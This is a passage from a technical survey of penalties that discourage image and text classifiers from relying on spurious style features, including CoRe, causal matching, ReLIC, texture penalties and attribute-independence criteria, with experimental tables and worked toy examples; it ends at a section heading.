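In practice, nobody knows how large the shift will be. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen suggest using the largest λ that does not considerably increase the validation loss, but this may give little protection against the shift. In the toy model, a user willing to lose 2.4 points of accuracy would choose λ = 3. The two weights are then equal, and the model is right only half the time when s is reversed.

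### Experiments

Most of the experiments used small convolutional networks and photographs of celebrities. In the main one, the task was to detect glasses. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen compressed the training photographs of people with glasses, which lowered the image quality so little that people can barely see the difference. The unpenalised network had an error rate of 2% on test images with the same pattern. When they instead compressed the test photographs of people without glasses, its error rate was 65%, worse than guessing.

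They then grouped photographs of the same person wearing glasses. Of the 20,000 training images, 5,000 counted as grouped examples. With the penalty, the error rate was 28% when the correlation was reversed, but the penalty raised the error rate from 2% to 13% when the correlation was unchanged.

Photographs of the same person also differ in pose, background and many other respects. When each of 5,000 photographs was instead paired with a copy of itself at a different level of compression, the penalised network's error rate under the reversed correlation fell to 13%. The copies barely helped the unpenalised network, because they all showed people with glasses and were all compressed, so low quality still predicted glasses. Only the penalty used the information that each pair showed the same scene.

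The table compares this experiment, using the groups of photographs of the same person, with three others.

| Task | Style feature | Grouped examples | Error without shift, unpenalised → CoRe | Error with shift, unpenalised → CoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses or no glasses | image quality | 5,000 | 2% → 13% | 65% → 28% |
| Adult or child (stick figures) | movement | 50 | 3% → 4% | 41% → 9% |
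| Man or woman | glasses | 500 | 2.0% → 5.9% | 38.5% → 24.1% |
| Elephant or horse | colour | 250 | 24% → 30% | 52% → 30% |

The stick figures come closest to the ideal case. The core feature is height, since adults are taller than children, but in the training data children also move more. Fifty pairs, each showing the same person in slightly different positions, were enough to remove most of the network's reliance on movement. With 20 pairs the results varied greatly between runs, and 500 or 2,000 pairs made little difference compared with 50.

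In the third experiment, men usually wore glasses in the training data and women usually did not. The figures in the table are for groups divided equally between men and women. When all the groups showed men, the error rate with the shift was 35.7%, compared with 49.4% for the unpenalised network. The error rate without the shift rose to 10.1%. It therefore seems worth collecting groups from every class. The penalty also reduced the error rate with the shift from 30.3% to 21.7% for a simple classifier that used features from a large pretrained network.

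The elephant experiment paired 250 photographs with greyscale copies. Elephants are already nearly grey, so the copies looked much like the originals. The penalised network's error rate was still about 30% when the test elephants were reddish-brown and the horses were grey.

CoRe can also make better use of artificially altered images than training on them as ordinary extra data. When 200 rotated copies were added to a set of 10,000 handwritten digits, a network trained in the ordinary way had a 22% error rate on rotated digits. Using CoRe to pair the same copies with their originals reduced the error rate to 10%.

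### Is it just regularisation?

Several attribution penalties improved accuracy even with meaningless masks, so CoRe may also work by regularising the network in a general way. The unpenalised networks in these experiments already used weight decay, but a stronger penalty of almost any kind might still have helped.

Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen tested this by changing the groups. As the toy model predicts, the penalty did not improve accuracy under the shift when they grouped the photographs in the man-or-woman task by class alone. In another experiment, where people with glasses appeared in brighter photographs, pairing different people with the same label gave a much smaller benefit than pairing photographs of the same person. Knowing which photographs show the same person therefore seems to account for most of the gain.

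They also measured how the penalty changes the network's scores. A network can reduce the variance within groups by shrinking all its scores, which changes none of its decisions, so they divided the variance within groups by the variance between groups. Stronger weight decay reduced both variances but not their ratio, while a stronger CoRe penalty reduced the ratio.

This comparison used five small training sets with no deliberately added spurious feature. Each contained fewer than 300 photographs of ten people, and the task was again to detect glasses. In such a small sample, people wearing glasses may happen to be outdoors more often, for example, and the network may learn this accidental correlation. CoRe reduced the error rate on new people for all five sets. The rates ranged from 18.1% to 26.0% without the penalty and from 14.8% to 21.5% with it.

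On the first of these sets, the average variance within groups of test images was 18.9 for the unpenalised network and 0.7 for the penalised one, so the invariance carried over to people who were not in the training data. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen suggest using this comparison to check for spurious features. If the unpenalised network has a much larger variance within groups than the penalised one, it probably relies on style.

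### The cost when nothing shifts

CoRe raised the error rate on test data without a shift in every experiment in the table. Some of this increase is unavoidable, as in the toy model, and the rest may come from core features that vary within the groups.

Whether CoRe is worthwhile depends on how often the correlation is reversed in use. For image quality, CoRe raises the error rate by 11 percentage points when the correlation is the same as in training and lowers it by 37 when the correlation is reversed, so it lowers the average error rate if the correlation is reversed in more than about 23% of images. The threshold is about 21% for the man-or-woman and animal tasks, and 3% for the stick figures.

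### When nobody knows which images match

Many datasets contain no record of which images show the same object. Mahajan, Tople and Sharma (2020), in *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching*, extend CoRe's causal model to data from several known sources, such as hospitals, and try to infer which images match. They penalise the distance between the representations of matched images from different sources.

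They first show why it isn't enough to make the representation's distribution within each class the same across sources. Suppose an image has two values, x₁ = c + a and x₂ = a, where c is the core feature, positive for class 1 and negative for class 0, and a is a style value that depends on the source.

| Source | a | c in class 1 | c in class 0 | x₁ in class 1 | x₁ in class 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
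| Training source 1 | 1 | 1 to 3 | −2 to 0 | 2 to 4 | −1 to 1 |
| Training source 2 | 2 | 0 to 2 | −3 to −1 | 2 to 4 | −1 to 1 |
| New source | 0 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 |

All the values are uniformly distributed over these ranges. Within each class, x₁ has the same distribution in both training sources, and the rule "class 1 if x₁ is above 1.5" classifies every training example correctly. In the new source, the rule recognises only a quarter of class 1, and its overall accuracy is 62.5%. A penalty on matched objects would rule out this use of x₁, because x₁ changes by 1 when the same object moves from one training source to the other. The difference x₁ − x₂ equals c, which does not change when the object moves, and it classifies every example correctly.

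To infer the matches, Mahajan and colleagues assume that images of the same class have more similar core features than images of different classes. Their method has four steps:

1. Pair each image at random with images of the same class from other sources.
2. Train a representation that brings the paired images together and pushes images of different classes apart.
3. Replace each partner with the nearest image of the same class from another source, and repeat from step 2.
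4. Train the classifier with the penalty on the final pairs.

They tested this on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, training the networks on images rotated by 30° and 45° and testing them on images rotated by 0° and 90°. They also used synthetic data with a simple spurious feature and a more complicated core feature. For this data, they made the ideal pairs by matching the core feature directly.

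| Pairs used in the penalty | Synthetic data | Rotated digits | Rotated clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 59.7% | 26.1% |
| Random images of the same class | 59.5% | 63.8% | 26.9% |
| Inferred matches | – | 69.7% | 33.0% |
| True matches | 77.8% | 80.4% | 41.8% |

Inferring the matches gave about half the benefit of knowing them, or slightly less. In a version with more rotation angles, only 29% of the inferred digit pairs and 18% of the inferred clothing pairs were true matches. In further tests where only some of the pairs were correct, accuracy rose with the share of true matches.

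The results on chest X-rays were mixed. Every healthy patient's X-ray was moved downwards in the training images, which came from two sources, but not in the test images, which came from a third. With one source as the test set, accuracy was 55.1% without a penalty, 58.2% with inferred matches, and 64.3% when the method also used pairs of original and altered images. A network trained on the test source itself reached 73.8%. With another source as the test set, none of the matching methods beat the unpenalised network's 60.9%. Mahajan and colleagues suspect that the X-rays in the training sources were too varied.

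Inferred matches may also share the spurious feature, a weakness that true matches need not have. If coloured patches appear beside benign lesions in every hospital, the nearest match for a lesion with a patch may well be another lesion with a patch. The patch then doesn't vary within the pair, so the penalty doesn't discourage the network from using it. *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (2022) describes a similar problem for methods that look for a predictor that works equally well in several groups of data. If a spurious correlation is the same in all the groups, the predictor may still depend on it.

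### Pairs made for the purpose

A user who suspects that a particular feature is spurious can create pairs of images that differ only in that feature. This loses CoRe's ability to handle style features the user hasn't named, but a few good pairs can be very effective.

*Invariance Pair Guidance* (Surner, Khelil and Bothmann, 2025) replaces the penalty with a separate corrective training step. For each image, the method multiplies every activation in the last hidden layer by its weight for each class, which gives a table of contributions to the class scores. The corrective step reduces the distance between the tables of the two images in a pair. It also keeps the tables of images from different classes at least a fixed distance apart, so that the network can't reduce the distance within pairs by producing the same table for every image.

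An ordinary training step follows. If the network assigns different classes to the two images in too many pairs, the method makes this step's gradient shorter than the corrective step's. The user doesn't have to choose λ, but does have to set the tolerated share of disagreements and the relative length of the two gradients.

They tested the method on three datasets:

| Task | Spurious feature | Pairs | Measure | Unpenalised | With pairs |
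|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits in two classes | colour | 1,208 | accuracy with colour reversed | 16.1% | 72.8% |
| Waterbird or landbird | background | 124 | worst-group accuracy | 37.9% | 86.3% |
| Blond hair or not | gender | 1,208 | worst-group accuracy | 47.8% | 74.7% |

On the digits, the method almost matched a network trained on greyscale images (73.1%). A quarter of the labels in this dataset are deliberately wrong, so no method should be expected to exceed 75%. Bai, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *From Invariant Representations to Invariant Data*, also use pairs, but they find the directions in which the paired images differ and remove them from the input. This is close to what CoRe does in the linear theorem. Surner and colleagues quote 69.3% accuracy for this method on the digits, and suggest that their own handles non-linear effects better.

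The bird dataset is Waterbirds-100, on which the energy loss, using boxes around the birds, had reached only 56.1%. Even 40 pairs gave a worst-group accuracy of 83.9%. But the comparison is uneven, because the pairs include birds pasted onto the opposite background, combinations that are missing from the training set.

Classifying hair colour was harder. An image-editing model changed the apparent gender of the person in each photograph, with instructions to keep the hair colour and identity. But the two images in a pair differed in more than the spurious feature, because gender and hairstyle are closely linked in these photographs and the edits left artefacts. Average accuracy fell from 94.9% to 90.8%, and worst-group accuracy varied by about 8 points between runs. A method that needs no pairs, and gives more weight to examples that a first network got wrong, reached a worst-group accuracy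 of 81.1%. Surner and colleagues conclude that such tasks need carefully selected pairs.

The method took about three times as long as ordinary training, although smaller batches of pairs could cut this to about 1.5 times with similar accuracy. Making good pairs is likely to take the most effort. This is much easier when the change is a simple operation such as rotation or cropping, because a program can then make a pair from any image. Self-supervised learning, which trains representations without labels, uses pairs made this way.

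## Penalising sensitivity to chosen transformations and to texture statistics

A designer who has no grouped photographs or attribute labels can still decide in advance what counts as style. The designer can choose transformations that should not change the answer, such as cropping an image, distorting its colours or blurring it. Style is then whatever these transformations alter. Alternatively, the designer can name a low-level statistic of the image, usually its texture, and discourage the network from using it. Neither method requires inspecting individual images, but the result depends on whether the designer's choice suits the task.

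### Altered copies with and without a penalty

Data augmentation, the usual way to use transformations, adds altered copies of the training images with their original labels. A consistency penalty instead adds a loss term for any difference between the network's outputs for two copies of the same image, much as CoRe does for grouped images.

In the toy model, suppose the transformation adds noise of variance 0.25 to the style feature s. Transforming every training example raises the average squared error by 0.25·w_s², so augmentation already penalises w_s, but with a fixed weight. The squared difference between the outputs for two transformed copies of an example averages 0.5·w_s², and the user can multiply this penalty by any λ.

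| Training | w_c | w_s | Accuracy in training | Accuracy with s reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No transformation | 0.167 | 0.667 | 98.7% | 9.0% |
| Augmentation | 0.250 | 0.500 | 98.3% | 24.0% |
| Augmentation and consistency penalty, λ = 10 | 0.458 | 0.083 | 88.0% | 79.2% |

Augmentation alone would produce the results in the last row if the noise had a variance of 5.25. But real transformations have limits. For example, darkening a photograph too much hides the lesion. A penalty can enforce the invariance more strongly without more extreme images, and it can also use unlabelled images.

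### A consistency penalty without labels

Mitrovic, McWilliams and colleagues (2020), in *Representation Learning via Invariant Causal Mechanisms*, built such a penalty into self-supervised learning. Their method, ReLIC, starts from contrastive learning, in which the network has to work out which image in a batch an altered copy came from. For image i, the probability it gives to candidate j is

p_ab(j | i) = exp(φ(x_i^a, x_j^b)/τ) / Σ_m exp(φ(x_i^a, x_m^b)/τ)

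Here a and b are two transformations, φ measures the similarity of two representations, and τ is a constant that sets how strongly the most similar candidate dominates. ReLIC minimises

−Σ_i log p_ab(i | i) + α Σ_i KL(p_ab(· | i), p_cd(· | i))

averaged over choices of transformations. The first term is the contrastive loss. The second compares the probabilities under one pair of transformations with those under another, using the KL divergence, which is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The penalty weight is α.

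For example, suppose there are three candidates and the first is correct. With one pair of transformations the probabilities are 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, and with another they are 0.8, 0.05 and 0.15. The contrastive loss is 0.22 in both cases, but the KL divergence between the two distributions is 0.11. The penalty therefore discourages the network from rating an image as more similar to one incorrect candidate when the image is bright and to the other when it is dark.

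The argument for this penalty uses a causal model in which content and style are independent and together produce the image, but only content affects the labels of later tasks. Changing the style then leaves the relation between content and label intact, so a good representation should give the same predictions whatever the style. Transformations stand in for changes of style because nobody can directly change the style of an existing photograph. The later tasks are unknown, but telling every image apart is a finer task than any of them. Mitrovic and colleagues prove that a representation invariant for the finer task is also invariant for the coarser ones, but the contrastive term alone does not guarantee that invariance.

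The independence assumption is awkward for spurious features. If patches appear only beside benign lesions, style and content are dependent in the training data.

The table gives results for ResNet-50 networks. SimCLR uses the contrastive loss without the penalty. BYOL trains the network to match its representation of one copy of an image to a slowly updated network's representation of another copy, with no contrastive term. Corruption error measures mistakes on noisy, blurred and otherwise degraded images.

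| Method | ImageNet accuracy | Corruption error (lower is better) | Error on artistic renditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training with labels | – | 76.7 | 63.9% |
| SimCLR | 69.3% | 87.5 | 81.7% |
| ReLIC | 70.3% | 76.4 | 77.4% |
| BYOL | 74.3% | 72.3 | 77.0% |
| ReLIC with a slowly updated network | 74.8% | 70.8 | 76.2% |

The penalty helped much more on degraded images than on ordinary ones, as we would expect from an invariance penalty. The gains over BYOL were small, perhaps because BYOL already penalises disagreement between copies. On artistic renditions, a network trained with labels still did much better than any of the others.

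Mitrovic and colleagues also trained agents to play 57 Atari games. Agents trained with ReLIC beat human scores on 51 games, compared with 49 for SimCLR and 34 for agents that only received augmented images. Most of ReLIC's advantage over augmentation alone therefore seems to come from contrastive learning rather than the penalty.

### When this training isolates content

Content and style need not be independent in a theorem proved by von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (2021). They write an image as x = f(c, s) and its altered copy as x̃ = f(c, s̃), where c is content and s is style. An encoder g, whose outputs lie between 0 and 1, minimises

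E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x))

H is the entropy, which is largest when the representations spread out evenly. Contrastive learning approximates this loss when each image has many others to compare with. The main conditions are:

- f is smooth and invertible, so the image determines its content and style exactly.
- Content and style vary continuously, and all combinations of them can occur in the original data.
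- The transformations never change the content.
- Every style variable has some chance of changing, and can then take any value close to its old one.
- The encoder has as many outputs as there are content variables.

With unlimited data and perfect optimisation, g(x) is then an invertible function of c, so it keeps all the information about content and does not change when only style changes. The first term of the loss rules out any dependence on style, because that would give the two copies different representations. The entropy term prevents g from discarding content, because the representations would then be less spread out.

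In a simulation with five content and five style variables, the representation predicted content with an R² (the share of variation explained) of at least 0.98 in every setting. The R² for style was 0.07 when all the variables were independent and 0.80 when style depended on content. So a representation that ignores style may still predict it when style depends on content.

The skin photographs do not meet the second condition, because the archive has no malignant lesion beside a patch. A more general problem is that the method treats whatever the transformations never change as "content". If they leave a style factor untouched, the entropy term rewards the network for keeping it. Cropping, blurring and colour distortion do not normally add or remove a patch, so this training does not teach the network to ignore patches. If a transformation alters real evidence, the network learns to discard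 that evidence as style.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested common transformations on computer-generated images of seven kinds of object under coloured lights. They then tried to recover the object's class and the colour of the background from the representation.

| Transformation | Accuracy on object class | R² for background colour |
|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 42% | 0.01 |
| Large crops | 28% | 1.00 |
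| Small crops | 14% | 1.00 |
| Rotation | 33% | 0.99 |
| Rotation and colour distortion | 59% | 0.01 |
| Large crops and colour distortion | 97% | 0.01 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 100% | 0.02 |

With small crops alone, the representation captured the background colour perfectly and the object's class no better than chance. The background colour survives cropping and is an easy way to match two copies of an image. Colour distortion removes this shortcut, so when it is combined with cropping, the class becomes the most useful thing to encode.

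None of these transformations is meant to change the class, so in theory every row should show high accuracy. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest that real transformations break the theorem's conditions, for instance by changing several factors together or by introducing colours absent from the original images. When they instead changed the hue, position or rotation settings in the program that draws the images, the class was always recoverable. The size of the representation also mattered in their simulation, where an encoder with too many outputs used the spare ones for style and one with too few lost some of the content.

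### Colour as style and as evidence

Colour is style in ColorMNIST because it does not affect which digit an image shows, but in pictures of stained tissue or skin it can be part of the diagnosis. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) measured how much accuracy networks lose when the test images are converted to greyscale. Networks for everyday photographs lost little, but accuracy dropped substantially on four of five medical datasets. The fifth consists of chest X-rays, which are already greyscale.

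Colour distortion would therefore suit the digits but could do harm in pathology. However, the greyscale test shows only what networks rely on, and some of that reliance may be spurious, for example if laboratories stain their samples differently. Mild colour changes that mimic these differences in staining would be safer than removing colour.

### Penalising and removing texture

Geirhos and colleagues reported in 2018 that networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify by texture, whereas people tend to use shape. This finding strongly influenced methods that target texture. Because texture is local, one approach is to penalise how well the network can predict the label from small patches. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019) proposed this approach as patch-wise adversarial regularisation (PAR).

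Let g(x)_p be the activations at position p of an early layer, which depend only on a small patch of the image. A side classifier h tries to predict the label from each position separately, using the same weights everywhere. The main network minimises

ℓ(f(g(x)), y) − (λ/P) Σ_p ℓ(h(g(x)_p), y)

where ℓ is the prediction loss, f is the rest of the network and P is the number of positions. The minus sign means that the early layer gains by making h fail, while h keeps training to succeed. The network has to find patterns that appear only when it combines several patches. CDEP's penalty on single pixels rested on a similar assumption about colour.

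A common test for these methods is PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object. The network trains on three styles and is tested on the fourth. With AlexNet, an older image network, PAR averaged 71.3% accuracy, compared with 67.0% for a published baseline. The gain was largest on sketches, from 54.0% to 62.6%, which makes sense because sketches have no colour.

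Wang and colleagues also collected 50,000 sketches covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes. PAR raised AlexNet's accuracy on these sketches only from 12.0% to 13.1%. It corrected 1,617 of AlexNet's mistakes, such as an Afghan hound classified as a mop, but misclassified 1,098 sketches that AlexNet had classified correctly.

HEX, an earlier method from the same group, removes texture instead of penalising it. In *Learning Robust Representations by Projecting Superficial Statistics Out* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019), a separate block of the network computes a trainable version of the grey-level co-occurrence matrix. This matrix counts how often a pixel of one brightness lies next to a pixel of another, so it describes texture but not layout. On a mixture of four digit collections, the block's output predicted the collection with about 70% accuracy (25% by chance) but the digit with only about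 15% (10% by chance).

For each batch, let F_A be the class scores computed from the image features and texture together, and F_G the scores from texture alone. HEX trains on

F_L = (I − F_G(F_GᵀF_G)⁻¹F_Gᵀ) F_A

This is the part of F_A that a linear regression on F_G cannot explain. At test time, the network uses only the image features.

When texture predicts the label well, the projection also removes everything that the core evidence shares with texture. Suppose four examples have labels +, +, − and −, F_A is (3, 1, −1, −3), and F_G is (1, 1, −1, −1). The regression coefficient is 2, so F_L is (1, −1, 1, −1), which gets half of the labels wrong although F_A got them all right. Training can lower its loss by making the texture block useless, so that there is nothing to remove. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the block may learn "garbage information", in which case HEX behaves like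 an ordinary network. They also report that accuracy sometimes fluctuated dramatically during training.

On PACS, HEX averaged 70.2% accuracy, compared with 67.0% for the same baseline. On photographs of office objects, it helped only when the backgrounds changed between training and testing. Accuracy rose from 11.2% to 14.7% when the test source had very different backgrounds, but fell from 40.5% to 34.3% in one of the two cases where a training source had similar backgrounds.

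### Statistics of hidden features

Style can also appear in the statistics of a hidden layer. Each channel of a convolutional layer responds to some pattern across the image, and work on artistic style transfer has shown that the correlations between channels capture much of an image's colour and texture. Whitening would remove all these correlations, but it can also destroy content. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2021), in *RobustNet*, use transformations to choose which correlations to suppress:

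1. Rescale every channel to mean 0 and variance 1 within each image, and train the network for five epochs.
2. Compute the correlations between channels for each image and for a copy with altered colours and blur.
3. Find the correlations that change most between the two, on average over the training images.
4. Continue training, with a penalty on the average absolute value of those correlations.

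They trained networks to label every pixel of street scenes from a computer game, then tested them on images of real streets. The scores are the mean overlap between predicted and true regions.

| Method | Cityscapes | BDD-100K | Mapillary | The game itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 29.0% | 25.1% | 28.2% | 73.5% |
| Rescaled channels only | 33.9% | 32.3% | 37.8% | 72.9% |
| Penalty on all correlations | 33.2% | 32.7% | 37.4% | 72.1% |
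| Penalty on selected correlations | 36.6% | 35.2% | 40.3% | 72.1% |

Rescaling the channels produced most of the improvement. Penalising all the correlations added nothing on average, whereas penalising only the selected ones added nearly three points on each real dataset. Training also included ordinary colour and blur augmentation, so the penalty seems to provide a benefit that augmentation does not.

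Nam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Domain Gap by Reducing Style Bias*, use simpler statistics. In their style-agnostic network, or SagNet, style is the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each channel, and content is the spatial arrangement that remains. During training, the network replaces the activations z of an image with

σ̂ · (z − μ(z))/σ(z) + μ̂

where μ̂ and σ̂ are a random mixture of the image's own statistics and another image's. The classifier must still give the correct label, so this step is augmentation inside the network. SagNet adds a penalty by training a second classifier on the opposite combination, the image's own style with another image's content. The earlier layers then learn to make this classifier's predictions uniform over the classes, so that style no longer reveals the label. For unlabelled images, Nam and colleagues add a consistency penalty on the squared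 difference between predictions with and without the random style.

On PACS, SagNet raised the average accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 79.3% to 83.3%. Accuracy was 82.4% without the second classifier and 81.2% without the random styles. With AlexNet, SagNet raised accuracy from 71.7% to 75.5%. The unpenalised AlexNet was already slightly more accurate than the one trained with PAR, so differences in training between papers can be as large as the effect of a penalty.

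### Is texture spurious?

Geirhos and colleagues based their claim on cue-conflict images, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. They counted classifying this image as an elephant as a preference for texture. Burgert and colleagues object that the texture in these images often includes pieces of outline, and that it fills the background as well as the object, which makes it the stronger signal. Participants in the original study also chose their answers from silhouettes, which may have steered them towards shape.

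People can barely identify some of the textures. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) reports human agreement on the standard images of 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture, where 1 is perfect agreement. It proposes new test images, with agreement of 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture.

Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of evidence at a time instead of making two kinds conflict. They disrupted local shape by cutting each image into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffling the pieces. They suppressed texture by smoothing surfaces but keeping the edges. The table gives the share of the original accuracy that remained. CLIP is a model trained to match images with captions.

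| Viewer | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP | 76% | 95% | 98% |

They conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape. The evidence is good but not decisive, because the smoothing left about half of the texture intact by their own measures, and shuffling creates artificial edges that may disrupt a network's predictions. Still, a penalty on local patterns would also discourage the use of local shape, which is often legitimate evidence.

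In some tasks, texture is a useful feature rather than a spurious one. Smoothing the texture substantially reduced accuracy on all five collections of aerial and satellite images that Burgert and colleagues tested. A field or a residential area has a characteristic surface pattern but no fixed outline. Burgert and colleagues also cite a warning from skin lesion research that pushing networks towards shape may be counterproductive in that field. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that PAR can reduce accuracy on familiar data when local patterns do predict the label.

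Even for everyday objects, a stronger preference for shape does not reliably improve generalisation. Increasing the weight of SagNet's adversarial penalty kept strengthening the preference for shape, but accuracy on PACS peaked at a weight of about 0.1. Burgert and colleagues cite two other studies. One suggests that training on stylised images can improve robustness independently of shape preference, and the other finds that neither a preference for shape nor one for texture reliably predicts generalisation.

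The older view that standard networks rely more on texture than on shape remains common. *ODF-Net* (2026), a paper on recognising degraded images, repeats it. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard networks rely more on texture when tested on small cue-conflict images, and that language guidance during training shifts them towards shape. Some of the same objections may apply to this test, because it also uses cue-conflict images.

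### Large pretrained models

The texture and feature-statistics methods were developed on networks such as AlexNet and ResNet, trained on thousands to about a million labelled images. Large pretrained models have since learned from far more varied collections. CLIP had no penalty on texture, yet its results in the table are close to those of people. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) trained CLIP models on controlled mixtures of images and found that they recognised objects in an unseen style much better when the training data covered more styles. Varied training data may therefore have much of the effect these penalties were meant to have.

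Adding an invariance penalty to such a model can also harm it. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) warns that simply forcing CLIP's representations to be the same across image styles risks making it forget what it learned in pretraining. The paper also questions whether current tests are hard enough, since the pretraining data may already contain images in the supposedly unseen styles. If the model has already seen many sketches, a high score on sketches is weak evidence that it generalises to new styles.

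No study seems to have compared PAR, HEX, selective whitening or SagNet with large pretrained models under the same conditions. But pretraining does not make penalties unnecessary for every spurious feature. Sarridis and colleagues found that larger CLIP-like models were hardly better than smaller ones at handling misleading backgrounds and nearby objects. Those features are task-specific, and neither a standard set of transformations nor a texture statistic would identify them.

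## Penalising dependence on a labelled attribute

Standard transformations may not alter a misleading background, but people can often record what it is. Hospital files, for instance, may already list the scanner used or the patient's sex. The value recorded for a training example is its *attribute label*. Training can then penalise statistical dependence between the attribute and the model's output or representation. Unlike CoRe, this penalty only covers attributes that somebody has named.

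### Measuring dependence

If a model's output is independent of a yes-or-no attribute, it has the same distribution in examples with and without the attribute. The *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) measures how far apart two distributions are. It is the largest difference that any function ω in a chosen set can show between their averages:

MMD(P, Q) = max over ω of (E_P[ω(a)] − E_Q[ω(b)])

The usual set consists of smooth functions defined by a kernel k(a, b), which is near 1 for similar values and near 0 for distant ones. The squared MMD is then

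average of k(a, a′) + average of k(b, b′) − 2 · average of k(a, b)

where a and a′ come from the first group, and b and b′ from the second. The table gives examples for k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)²), with two photographs in each group.

| Outputs with a patch | Outputs without a patch | Difference in averages | MMD² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 2 | 1 | 0.49 |
| 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0.77 |

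In the last row, the average of k is (1 + 0.018 + 0.018 + 1)/4 = 0.509 within the first group, 1 within the second, and 0.368 between them. This gives 0.509 + 1 − 2 × 0.368 = 0.773. A penalty on the difference between the groups' average outputs would miss this dependence. The user also has to choose the kernel's width. If k falls off too slowly, every value is near 1 and the MMD is near zero whatever the outputs are.

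An adversarial penalty works as in PAR, except that the side classifier predicts the attribute instead of the label. A gradient reversal layer between the main network and this classifier makes the method easy to program. The layer passes activations forward unchanged but flips the sign of the gradient on the way back. This approach needs no kernel, but it can only remove dependence that the side classifier can detect.

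### Which independence to enforce

The user wants the prediction to stay the same if only the attribute changes, and independence is a stand-in for this invariance. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, call this invariance *counterfactual invariance*. Let X(z) be the input we would have seen if the attribute had been z and all else had stayed the same. A model f is counterfactually invariant if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

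Ordinary data never contain both X(z) and X(z′) for the same example, so Veitch and colleagues derive a condition that every counterfactually invariant model must satisfy in the observed data. The condition depends on how the data were generated.

| How the data arose | Example | Where the output must be independent of the attribute |
|---|---|---|
| The label causes the input | A reviewer's rating of a film shapes the review, and the attribute is the film's genre | Within each label |
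| The input causes the label, and a common cause links label and attribute | Readers vote on whether a review is helpful, and the attribute is its sentiment. People who review books are more upbeat, and book buyers vote more generously | Overall |
| The input causes the label, and selection links label and attribute | The dataset includes some combinations of votes and sentiment more often than others | Within each label |

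The last case also requires the association to be "purely spurious", meaning that once we know the attribute, the part of the input that the attribute does not affect is enough to predict the label.

A counterfactually invariant model can use only that unaffected part. When readers vote on a finished review, the unaffected part is independent of sentiment unless selection links them, so the model's output should also be independent of sentiment overall. When the label instead affects the text, it also affects the unaffected part. Because the label is correlated with the attribute, even a perfectly invariant output will be correlated with the attribute overall, but not among examples with the same label.

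Fairness researchers use the same conditions for attributes such as race or sex. They call overall independence "demographic parity" and independence within each label "equalised odds".

### Overall independence in the toy model

In the toy model, the label produces both the core feature c and the style feature s, much as a disease produces the appearance of a lesion. The score w_c·c + w_s·s should therefore be independent of s within each label. To see what happens if we instead penalise dependence across all labels together, suppose s is the recorded attribute and the penalty is λ times the squared covariance between s and the score. This penalty is simpler than the MMD but detects only linear dependence.

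Over the whole dataset, the covariance is w_c + 1.25·w_s. It is nonzero even for a model that uses only c, because c and s both follow the label, so a very large λ forces w_s = −0.8·w_c. Within each label, the covariance is only 0.25·w_s, so a very large λ forces w_s to zero and does not constrain w_c.

| Penalty | w_c | w_s | Accuracy in training | Accuracy with s reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
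| None | 0.167 | 0.667 | 98.7% | 9.0% |
| Overall covariance | 0.167 | −0.133 | 57.4% | 95.3% |
| Covariance within each label | 0.500 | 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% |

The overall penalty makes the weight on s negative to cancel the part of c that follows the label, and training accuracy falls almost to chance. Accuracy is high when s is reversed only because the negative weight happens to help there. If the penalty ruled out every kind of dependence, a linear model would have to set both weights to zero.

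### Why independence is not enough

Independence is necessary for counterfactual invariance but does not guarantee it, because the penalty compares distributions of scores and not the scores of individual photographs with and without a patch. Suppose v is +1 if a photograph has a patch and −1 if not, and u is +1 or −1 depending on which side of the image the lesion is on. If both sides are equally likely, regardless of patch and label, the score c + u·v has the same distribution with and without patches within each label, so the MMD is zero. But adding a patch to a photograph still changes its score by 2, upwards for half of the photographs and downwards for the rest.

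Independence can also be misleading if some values of the attribute never appear in the training data, or if an unrecorded common cause affects both the attribute and the input. Veitch and colleagues regard this as a basic limit of observational data.

They tested the penalties by fine-tuning BERT on Amazon reviews. In one experiment, they altered the words "the" and "a" according to a random attribute that was correlated with the review's score. The score shapes the text, so the theory favours the within-label penalty. With this penalty, switching the attribute in test reviews changed 1.4% of predictions. The best result with the overall penalty was 2.8%, and making that penalty strong enough to improve invariance reduced accuracy.

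With sentiment as the attribute, they swapped positive and negative adjectives in real reviews. The matching penalty made predictions less sensitive to the swaps, both when the label caused the text and when the text caused the label. The overall penalty made the model more sensitive when the label caused the text. The matching penalty also gave the best accuracy when the correlation changed, but it lowered accuracy somewhat when the correlation stayed the same. When predicting helpfulness, the unpenalised model did worse than guessing under the largest shift.

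A third test used pairs of sentences that contradict each other, agree or do neither. The second sentence in a contradictory pair often contains a word such as "not". Annotators wrote these second sentences to fit a given label. As predicted, only the within-label penalty improved accuracy on the worst group.

### Weighting the data first

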